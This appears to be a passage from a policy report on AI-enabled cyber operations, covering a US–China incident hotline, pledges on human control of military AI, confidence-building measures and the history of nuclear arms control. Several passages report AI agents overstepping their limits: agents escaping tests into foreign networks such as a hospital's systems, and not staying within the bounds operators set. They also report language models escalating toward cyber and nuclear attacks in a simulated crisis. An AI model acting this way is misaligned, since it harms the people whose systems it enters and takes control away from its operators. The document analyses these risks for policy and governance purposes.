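A state could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

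A warning sent before the victim discovers an intrusion is some evidence that it was accidental, since a spy agency would not give away its own access. A later notice doesn't provide this assurance, because a guilty state would no longer have secret access to protect. A government could also exploit a real accident. American intelligence officers might want to read patient records that an AI agent had copied, for example, and a promise to delete them would be impossible to check. The channel would work best if each side treated the other's notices as claims to test over several incidents. A country would soon lose credibility if it reported many accidents, all in systems its spies would want to access.

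It is also concerning that US officials have struggled to reach China in earlier crises. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The embassy bombing is the closer parallel to the hospital case because Washington wanted to explain a mistake there too. It said the planners had used an outdated map, but China never accepted that explanation.

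Sun replies that the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, and do not have to build strategic trust first. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods. The hospital case is also more favourable than the embassy case in one respect, because China can immediately use a warning about an agent that is still running, whatever it thinks of the sender. That gives technicians a reason to read the message even if their leaders refuse to talk. But if technicians need permission from above to acknowledge it, the channel could fail as the telephone did in 1999. Regular test messages and small, routine notices would show in peacetime whether anyone answers.

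Some Americans will object that a warning gives a competitor too much information. It shows which company lost control of an agent and that its safeguards failed, and a series of warnings would reveal a good deal about how American models behave. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models to train their own, an accusation China called groundless. Few officials in Washington would want to give those companies more information. China runs a similar risk when it replies, because confirming what the agent reached would show where a hospital's defences are weak.

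Much of the sensitive information can stay out of the messages, because the victim needs addresses and times, not the model's design or the details of the failed safeguard. Such incidents also tend to become public anyway. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and outside investigators published long reports within seven weeks. Triolo nevertheless thinks that whether the channel lasts depends on how it protects sensitive information, and the published texts contain nothing on this.

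Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing argues in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. This describes American policy fairly, and Bessent would probably not dispute it. The policy need not prevent an incident channel, because a warning about a hospital does not require either side to slow down, but it does make wider cooperation unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship will allow.

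Yuyuan Tantian also wants China to participate fully in international discussion of AI and wants other countries to have a say. A channel between two governments does not help a country in Australia's position, and it would be odd if Washington promised to warn Beijing within hours about an agent in a Chinese hospital's systems while an ally waited 84 days. The two powers could avoid this by sending the same form of notice to any country whose systems an agent had entered.

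The most serious practical problem is that companies may not report incidents, and the governments can share only what they know. The Straits Times' account of the September talks lists private-sector involvement as missing. A company that discovers its agent in a foreign hospital faces lawsuits, investigations and perhaps a ban on further tests, so its lawyers will advise it to confirm the facts before telling anyone. A legal duty to report, with a short deadline and some protection for companies that meet it, would help. However, Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and a reporting law written to satisfy an agreement with China would be easy to attack in Congress.

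Such a law would also miss agents that outsiders run on open-weight models, because the developer would have nothing to report. In those cases the two governments would again have to rely on asking each other questions, with little evidence on either side.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required developers to show that their test environments could contain an agent, fewer agents would reach a foreign hospital. Those rules would have to cover testing as well as release, because the agents that entered Hugging Face were still being tested.

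## Pledges on military AI and human control

The US–China incident channel is for AI systems that go wrong. Since 2023, governments have also made pledges about the deliberate military use of AI, and most call for some form of human control or responsibility. The officials who drafted them were thinking mainly of drones and targeting software, so it takes a close reading to tell whether a pledge applies when a military sends an AI agent into a rival's network.

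### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November, when other states began to endorse it. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers cyber operations because its definition of AI includes purely digital applications. Endorsing states promise to test their military AI, to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If State A had kept these promises, the officers who sent an agent into State B's port would at least have had a way to stop it.

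By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia had not. Shoker and colleagues describe the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing announced in October 2023, as China's alternative. The declaration covers only military use. The NSA belongs to the US Defense Department, but many of the agencies that break into foreign networks are civilian, including China's Ministry of State Security and the Russian service that Washington blamed for the SolarWinds intrusion. The declaration would not clearly bind those agencies even if Beijing and Moscow endorsed it.

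A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action there. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China, which had sent a delegation. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but feared restricting itself while its adversaries did not.

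The summit texts cover all military uses of AI, including cyber operations, but they set out only principles. Within three years, the summits also lost the support of both countries that build the most capable models.

### The General Assembly and the Geneva talks

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. The United States and China voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia argued that the subject belonged in Geneva, where states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014.

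Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A person who deploys an AI agent in a foreign network may face the same uncertainty.

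Talks on autonomous weapons probably do not cover cyber operations, even though AI agents resemble such weapons. States are discussing lethal weapons, and most cyber operations kill nobody. An agent also chooses its targets by reading files and scanning machines, which stretches the meaning of "sensor". The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it explicitly exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. China has said that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only those that nobody can stop once they have started, which would exclude an agent that its operators could recall.

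UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a binding agreement. On 4 September, a group of government experts had adopted by consensus a final report that set out elements for a future agreement but did not decide its legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Before the treaty's review conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

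The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise under which states will spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, a weaker commitment than negotiating a treaty. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that states would decide only at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the outcome a "significant achievement" that leaves the way to a binding text open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee a month earlier.

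Russia's conduct in Geneva makes its 2024 argument hard to take at face value. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that Russian officials initially blocked all formal discussion by refusing to approve the agenda, and that they tried to restrict the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers, but the conference refused. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block discussion this way. The Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want states to be ready to move the subject to a forum that doesn't require consensus. States did this with landmines in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

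| Agreement | Support | United States | China | Russia | Does it reach cyber operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Proposed it | No | No | Yes, if the military runs them |
| The Hague summit, 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | Not invited | In general terms |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No | No | In general terms |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | 159 votes to 2 | For | For | Against | In general terms |
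| A Coruña summit, 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | No | No | No | In general terms |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Consensus | Opposed binding rules | Joined consensus | Opposed binding rules | Probably not |

### What the presidents agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point.

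The Lima statement concerns what each country does with its own weapons. It does not forbid either country to send an AI agent into the other's nuclear command systems, and such an intrusion could expose the person deciding whether to launch to false information. Human control of the launch is worth less if that person cannot trust the warning system. Acton's proposal that states stay out of each other's nuclear command systems would cover such intrusions.

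The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a broader understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways that are not equivalent. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

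The choice of wording matters a great deal for cyber operations. Under the first version, an officer would have to take part before an AI system on a naval network could block one suspicious address. Under the third, it would be enough for an officer to launch an agent, even if the agent then spent a day and a half inside a rival's network choosing its own targets. Bessent also did not say what counts as major. Closing a port for two days might not qualify, and stealing data almost certainly would not.

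On AI, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general call for coordination on safety and for human control, and does not mention military decisions. The Indian site Moneycontrol reports that Xi made the same call at the White House in September, and China's 2023 initiative already included it. Beijing's published account therefore restates its standing policy on AI in general, without the new promise about armed forces that Washington has described.

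VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The leaders had time to produce a written text, since Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration the same day. In it, they agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that all three governments published similar versions. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its other subjects as UN reform, refined fuel and international courts.

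Bessent may still have reported the conversation correctly, since Xi could have agreed in private to something his officials preferred not to publish. But if a Chinese AI agent later acted without anyone's approval, Washington would have no Chinese text to quote, unlike with the Lima statement. Russia, which the United States also accuses of preparing and carrying out cyberattacks, was not part of the understanding.

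The United States has not turned the principle into domestic rules either. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility and skills as the military adopts AI, and that Congress has passed neither. In September Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could keep people involved in every major decision, but its officers would need to know what counts as involvement.

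### Human control when seconds count

Suppose that after the first attack, State B installs an AI system to defend its port. At three in the morning the system detects an agent moving towards the computers that direct the cranes. An agent like those in ARTEX can finish its work within minutes, so a duty officer who had to wake up, read the alert and approve a response might be too late.

The system could immediately disconnect the crane computers from the rest of the network. This would harm nobody outside B, and engineers could reconnect the computers in the morning. B would lose little by letting software make this decision alone, and a pledge forbidding that would make a successful attack more likely.

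Suppose state B's AI system traces an intruder to a rented server in a third country and could wipe the server. The server may also hold a clinic's records, or the attacker may have chosen it so that B would harm a bystander. B can reduce the risk of waiting by blocking all traffic from the server at the edge of its own network while an officer reviews the evidence. A workable rule would let AI act freely inside a state's own networks, as long as people can reverse the effects, and require a person's approval before it damages anything elsewhere.

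In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, told Wired that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that would block attacks automatically and could also strike back without human involvement. He worried that an attacker could disguise where an attack came from and cause the program to hit an innocent country. The NSA has not confirmed his account.

Military planners have a serious objection to rules requiring human control. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a fear shared by Chinese and American scholars that combat will become too fast for people to follow. A state that keeps people in charge would then lose to one that does not, so each has a reason to remove them even if both would rather not.

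This argument is stronger for defence than for attack. A defender can't choose when an intrusion begins, but an attacker usually can, and so has time to get approval. Once the operation is under way, however, an agent has to react to the defenders, and it would fail if it waited for an officer to approve every step. The officer can instead set limits beforehand, such as which systems the agent may touch and when it must stop. These limits work only if the agent obeys them, and the intrusions during tests in 2026 show that agents do not always stay within the bounds people set.

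Recalling an agent may also be impossible. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a drone without a radio link will continue its mission after its government has agreed to a ceasefire. An agent inside a network with no outside connection would also keep operating, and its victim would have good reason to think that the other side had broken the truce. An agent that shuts itself down unless it regularly receives an order to continue would be safer, but it would be useless in those isolated networks.

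A person's approval can also become a formality. Prompt Media mentions the risk that operators will automatically confirm a system's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions humans must make. There is some evidence that the recommendations could be bad. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate early, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. Those models are now old, and a simulated world run by another model is a poor guide to a real crisis. Still, the experiment suggests that an officer should be able to reject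 the machine's advice, which requires time and information as well as formal authority.

### Which confidence-building measures carry over

Horowitz and Scharre also collected possible CBMs for military AI, as ideas to study rather than firm recommendations. In 2024, UNIDIR published another list, Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which makes ten suggestions. Puscas discussed them that May with diplomats from every UN regional group. Neither list was written for cyber operations, but several of the ideas would work there.

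| Proposed measure | Proposed by | Use for AI-enabled cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between militaries on doctrine and scenarios | CNAS and Puscas | Good: officers could explain which steps an agent may take without approval |
| Openness about how militaries test AI | CNAS and Puscas | Good: a state can describe its tests without revealing an attack tool |
| Legal review of AI-enabled weapons | Puscas | Good, if states agree to review agents as they would weapons |
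| Reporting of AI incidents | Puscas | Good for accidents, but no state will report its own secret operations |
| Areas that autonomous systems must not enter | CNAS | Partial: a list of systems would replace a map, and the agent would have to recognise them |
| Marking systems to show how autonomous they are | CNAS | Poor for secret operations, possible for agents in tests |

Talks between militaries are the most promising of these. A Chinese officer would learn something useful if a US counterpart explained that American AI agents may search a network on their own but need human approval to damage it. The officer could not check the claim directly but could compare it with what Chinese defenders found over several years.

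A drone can carry a visible sign that no pilot controls it. A spy agency would never mark its AI agent this way, because the label would give the agent away. A company testing an agent has no such reason for secrecy and could make the agent attach an identifier to everything it sends. If the agent escaped, the victim could tell within minutes whose it was. An attacker might copy the identifier to make an attack look like an accident, so the identifier would need the kind of digital signature that also protects messages between governments.

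The record of similar measures justifies only modest expectations. Puscas reports that few parties to the Biological Weapons Convention regularly submit the voluntary forms about their research, and that some submit wrong information because agencies are short of time or do not talk to each other. Scientific changes can also make the forms outdated. A yearly report on how a military tests its AI would face the same problems, and a rival could mistake an innocent error for deceit.

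CNAS raises a more basic doubt, finding that the United States, China and Russia do not clearly have the shared interests in cyberspace that CBMs depend on. Some states want to avoid limits, and governments have not agreed on basic definitions. This was a fair judgement in 2021 and still holds for espionage. It holds less well for AI agents that act without orders, because no government gains when its own companies start a crisis by accident. Such agents were not a practical concern in 2021. Fujimoto and Benz also see CBMs as the nearer option. They think it may be too early for arms control over AI, partly because nobody has an equivalent of the physical measurements that inspectors use on missiles.

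States disagree about where such measures should lead. Pakistan and many non-aligned countries have said at the Geneva talks that CBMs can complement binding rules but not replace them. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not replace CBMs, which states would need with or without one.

### Separate forums and the dispute over the UN

AI agents that one military sends into another's network fall partly within the scope of several sets of talks, but none covers them fully. The Global Mechanism deals with ICT security, but it treats AI as one threat among many and has no mandate on how armed forces should control it. Diplomats who discuss military AI in the General Assembly or at the summits could take up cyber operations, but they have concentrated on weapons and targeting. The Geneva talks will probably leave cyber operations out. The US–China dialogue could include them, but economic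 officials run it.

Each forum has a reasonable excuse for leaving the subject to another. Dividing the work among forums also has some advantages, since Russia's obstruction in Geneva did not stop work elsewhere. But the officials who understand intrusions seldom meet those defining human control. The First Committee receives resolutions on both subjects, so it is the obvious place to connect them. It could ask the Global Mechanism to report on how the principles for military AI apply to cyber operations, without creating another body.

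The United States would probably object. It said during the committee's October 2026 debate that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control in the same debate. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets in war, and warned that the technology could make existing problems worse without human control.

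The Geneva conference partly supports the American position, because any of its 128 states could hold up the work, and one did so for days over procedure. Only a few countries have the most capable military AI, and two of them can reach an agreement faster than 193 states can. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came from a meeting between two such countries.

However, the United States also declined to sign at A Coruña, where the talks were outside the UN and Russia had no veto, so the venue can't be its only objection. Talks between great powers also leave out the countries most likely to suffer from those powers' mistakes. The server that State B wanted to wipe was in a third country, which would have no say in how Washington and Beijing defined a major military action. Governments that want international rules plan to meet next at the responsible military AI summit in Nairobi in April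 2027.

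## Nuclear and conventional arms control: how it worked and why it is under strain

Unlike nuclear treaties, none of the pledges on military AI sets a limit that another government can check by counting. From 1972 until February 2026, Washington and Moscow always had at least one treaty in force that capped some of their weapons. The last was New START, which ran for fifteen years and let each country's officers inspect the other's missile bases. Any proposal to limit AI-enabled cyber operations by treaty invites comparison with New START.

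### What New START limited

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, meaning the heavy bombers and long-range land- and submarine-based missiles that can reach the other country's homeland. Each side had until February 2018 to meet three caps, and both did. *START Counting*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists each side's starting figures.

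| What the treaty capped | Limit | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Russia was already below two of the New START caps. Critics argued in 2010 that Russia would probably reduce its forces without a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The figures partly support this argument, although the caps also kept Russia from building up again later.

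Under New START, each missile counted as the number of warheads actually on it. Under START, the 1991 treaty it replaced, the parties had assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number. New START counted a heavy bomber as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found nothing to count. A country could therefore comply and still have well over 1,550 weapons available. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), the cap of 800 launchers was meant to limit breakout, in which a country suddenly adds stored weapons to its force. The treaty did not limit stored missiles, but they are of little use without launchers.

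### How the two sides checked each other

When Russia built a new missile at its factory in Votkinsk, it had to notify the United States at least 48 hours before the missile left, so that American satellites could watch for it. It had to notify the United States again when the missile arrived. Both countries kept the missile's serial number and location in a shared database, and Russia had to report each later move between sites. If the Americans found the missile somewhere the database did not list, Russia had broken the treaty. Twice a year, each country sent the other updated figures, including the number of warheads deployed at each missile and submarine base. The State Department listed 43 types of notification.

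Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. To check that, each country could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. At a Russian missile base, the hosts first gave the American team a list of the warheads on every missile there. The team then picked one missile to inspect. The hosts could cover its warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. Negotiators had specified even the inspectors' flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews with former officials.

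The hosts had to declare their figures before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, one random inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, and ten inspections in a year would have a chance of about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A country that cheated on only one missile in a hundred would face about a 10 per cent chance of detection over ten inspections, but it would gain very few warheads. The inspections were therefore best at deterring cheating large enough to matter. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

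Each country also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to monitor it. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to settle complaints and clarify unclear wording.

Russia's later refusal to allow inspections gives a rough measure of what they had added. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence, based on satellites and other intelligence, that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead cap, and the department could not tell whether it had exceeded the cap by a small number for part of the year. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all doubt either.

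### How the treaties ended

New START was the last remaining agreement from a larger group. *New START Expiry* (2026), by two analysts at the British defence institute RUSI, describes how several of the others ended.

| Treaty | What it did | How it ended | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM), 1972 | Limited defences against long-range missiles | US withdrew in 2002 | It needed defences against hostile smaller states and terrorists |
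| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrew in 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | US left in 2020, Russia in 2021 | US: Russia restricted flights. Russia: US allies could still pass on their images |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | Capped tanks, artillery, aircraft and other arms | Russia withdrew in 2023 | NATO had expanded |
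| New START, 2010 | Capped strategic nuclear weapons | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | Russia: the West sought its defeat in Ukraine, and British and French weapons did not count |

The CFE Treaty applied limits and inspections to conventional forces. It capped NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact at 20,000 tanks each and also limited other heavy weapons. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing, and most of its members later joined NATO. Governments agreed on a revised text in 1999, which NATO countries refused to ratify while Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped applying the original treaty in 2007 and formally left in 2023.

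New START also ended in stages. The two countries halted inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to accept an American inspection team. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said he would not lift the suspension unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would respect the treaty's caps. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data as a countermeasure.

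New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the caps for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Washington did not take up the offer. President Trump told The New York Times in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Quincy Institute. The treaty expired on 5 February, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said a week later that Moscow would keep to the old caps as long as Washington did. But a State Department official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep to them, according to *No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*.

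### Why they ended

A violation seems to end a treaty mainly when the other party already doubts the treaty's value. Washington usually blames Russian violations when treaties end, and it had good grounds with the INF Treaty, since all of NATO accepted its finding about the banned missile. But the United States had publicly accused Russia of that violation in 2014 and stayed in the treaty for five more years. It did not rely on a violation when it left the ABM Treaty. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia's breaches of New START did not threaten American security.

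In the INF case, some of that doubt concerned China, which had never joined the treaty and had built up the kinds of missile it banned. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) lists this as one cause of the American withdrawal. It adds that China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled in five years, to about 600 warheads, and RUSI cites an American intelligence forecast of 1,500 by 2035. RUSI's analysts think this growth makes a bilateral treaty very hard to sustain. The United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, but each of them compares the American force only with its own, so any American increase looks to both like an attempt to get ahead.

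This explains why Washington was reluctant to renew the caps for a long period. It is a weaker reason for refusing one more year, because RUSI also finds that neither the United States nor Russia can begin a major build-up soon. China's growth also has little to do with Russia's decisions to leave the CFE Treaty and suspend New START. Russia has its own complaint about third countries, namely Britain and France.

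New technology weakened arms control mostly indirectly. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which banned the missile defences it wanted to build. Russia then worried that those defences, together with accurate conventional missiles, could leave it unable to retaliate. It developed the Sarmat missile, which can carry up to fifteen warheads, and two nuclear-powered weapons, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile. New START covered Sarmat but not the other two. This gap was probably manageable, since either party could raise a new kind of weapon in the treaty's joint commission, and the Federation of American Scientists thought that the uncovered types were too few to upset the balance. Russia's fear of losing its ability to retaliate was harder to resolve by amending the treaty's definitions.

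The effect of domestic politics is easiest to see in 2021, when New START was extended after a change of American president, although Russia and China had not changed. The Trump administration had tried and failed to negotiate a short extension in late 2020. Joe Biden took office on 20 January, and within two weeks he and Putin had extended the treaty for the full five years. In 2026 the treaty could not be extended again, and a new one would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where New START had passed with 71. Trump could still have matched Putin's offer, because a political promise does not need Senate approval.

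Arms control was breaking down before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Three of the five treaties had already ended, and the CFE Treaty had been in trouble for fifteen years. The war does explain when Russia suspended New START, and Putin explicitly made American support for Kyiv an obstacle to resuming inspections. The most plausible account of New START is that the war prevented inspections from resuming and that concern about China made Washington unwilling to keep the caps without them.

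### What the three governments want

American officials want an agreement that includes China and covers every kind of Russian nuclear weapon, including the short-range ones that New START left out. They argue that a treaty with Russia alone would constrain the United States while China catches up. Trump often says he wants "denuclearisation". But after meeting Xi and Putin in November 2026, he told Reuters that it was "very hard" for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026).

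Russia presents itself as the party that offered to keep the limits. It wants British and French weapons to count because both countries are American allies, and it objects to American missile defences. China says that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first because their arsenals are much larger. Instead of caps, it proposes that all five permanent members of the Security Council promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which critics call unenforceable. In May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly called the United States "irresponsible" for letting New START lapse, according to the Asia Society. That criticism fits Beijing's view that the largest arsenals should shrink first, but it is in tension with China's own build-up.

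### Risk reduction centres and the Shenzhen declaration

The nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 still work. Their staff are on duty around the clock to translate and pass on official messages. The centres carried the New START notifications, more than 2,300 in little over a year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), from the European foreign-policy institute ECFR, says that American officials used the link on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that the US alert was not aimed at Russia. The Obama administration used the same link in 2016 to send its message about election hacking.

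The United States and Russia still tell each other before launching long-range missiles. Russia has a similar agreement with China. The United States and China have no such agreement, although Beijing voluntarily warned Washington before two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and issued a declaration, which Global Times published in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In its two sentences on nuclear weapons, the presidents repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date and named no measures. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump,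 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had already endorsed the same formula in January 2022, when they also stated the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks later. The five governments have talked about nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants them to freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

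ECFR is more hopeful and suggests a three-way agreement on launch notices and a Chinese risk reduction centre. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country. China would be unlikely to reach that limit, but ECFR warns that it could be unstable without verification. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association notes in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may mean Beijing is willing to talk, or only that the remarks were short.

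### What carries over to cyber operations and AI

The third-party problem is worse in cyberspace than in the nuclear field. The United States and Russia still own most of the world's nuclear warheads, so a treaty between them covered most of the danger. Many more governments can run cyber operations, and anyone can download an open-weight model or a tool like ARTEX. A pact between the United States and China would leave out Russia, Israel, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups.

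AI also changes faster than missile technology. New START's definitions stayed usable for fifteen years because a new missile takes about a decade to develop. The treaty entered into force ten months after it was signed. In less time than that, AI models went from first completing an attack on a weakly defended simulated network to completing one on a hardened simulated network. A treaty that listed forbidden capabilities could be out of date before it took effect, so a standing body like the Bilateral Consultative Commission would matter more than the original list.

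A cyber treaty would need 67 Senate votes, just as a nuclear one does. The war in Ukraine mainly affects talks with Russia, but Taiwan could similarly affect talks with China. Beijing broke off its nuclear consultations with Washington over American arms sales to the island. Accusations of cheating on a cyber treaty would be harder to settle than those over missiles, which inspectors could see.

Cyber operations may also be adding to the strain on nuclear arms control. In May 2025 China and Russia condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers* reports that their objections included plans to stop missiles before launch. Specialists count cyberattacks as one way to do this. A government that fears its missiles will not fire has less reason to accept a cap on them. When New START expired, the promise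 not to interfere with monitoring satellites also ended, and CFR warns that analysts could now mistake a fault in an early-warning satellite for the start of an attack. An AI agent that entered a satellite's control network without orders could cause the same alarm.

RUSI's analysts conclude that arms control rests on political conditions that no procedure can create. They think New START depended on a brief period of cooperation and that a successor is unlikely. If rivals could not keep a treaty about objects they can count, they seem unlikely to agree on one about software. However, political conditions can change quickly, as they did when the INF Treaty was signed only four years after Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that rivals turn to arms control when they see that one part of their competition is bad for all of them.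 But the INF negotiators could build on years of earlier talks about missiles, while cyber negotiators would have no agreed definitions or trained inspectors.

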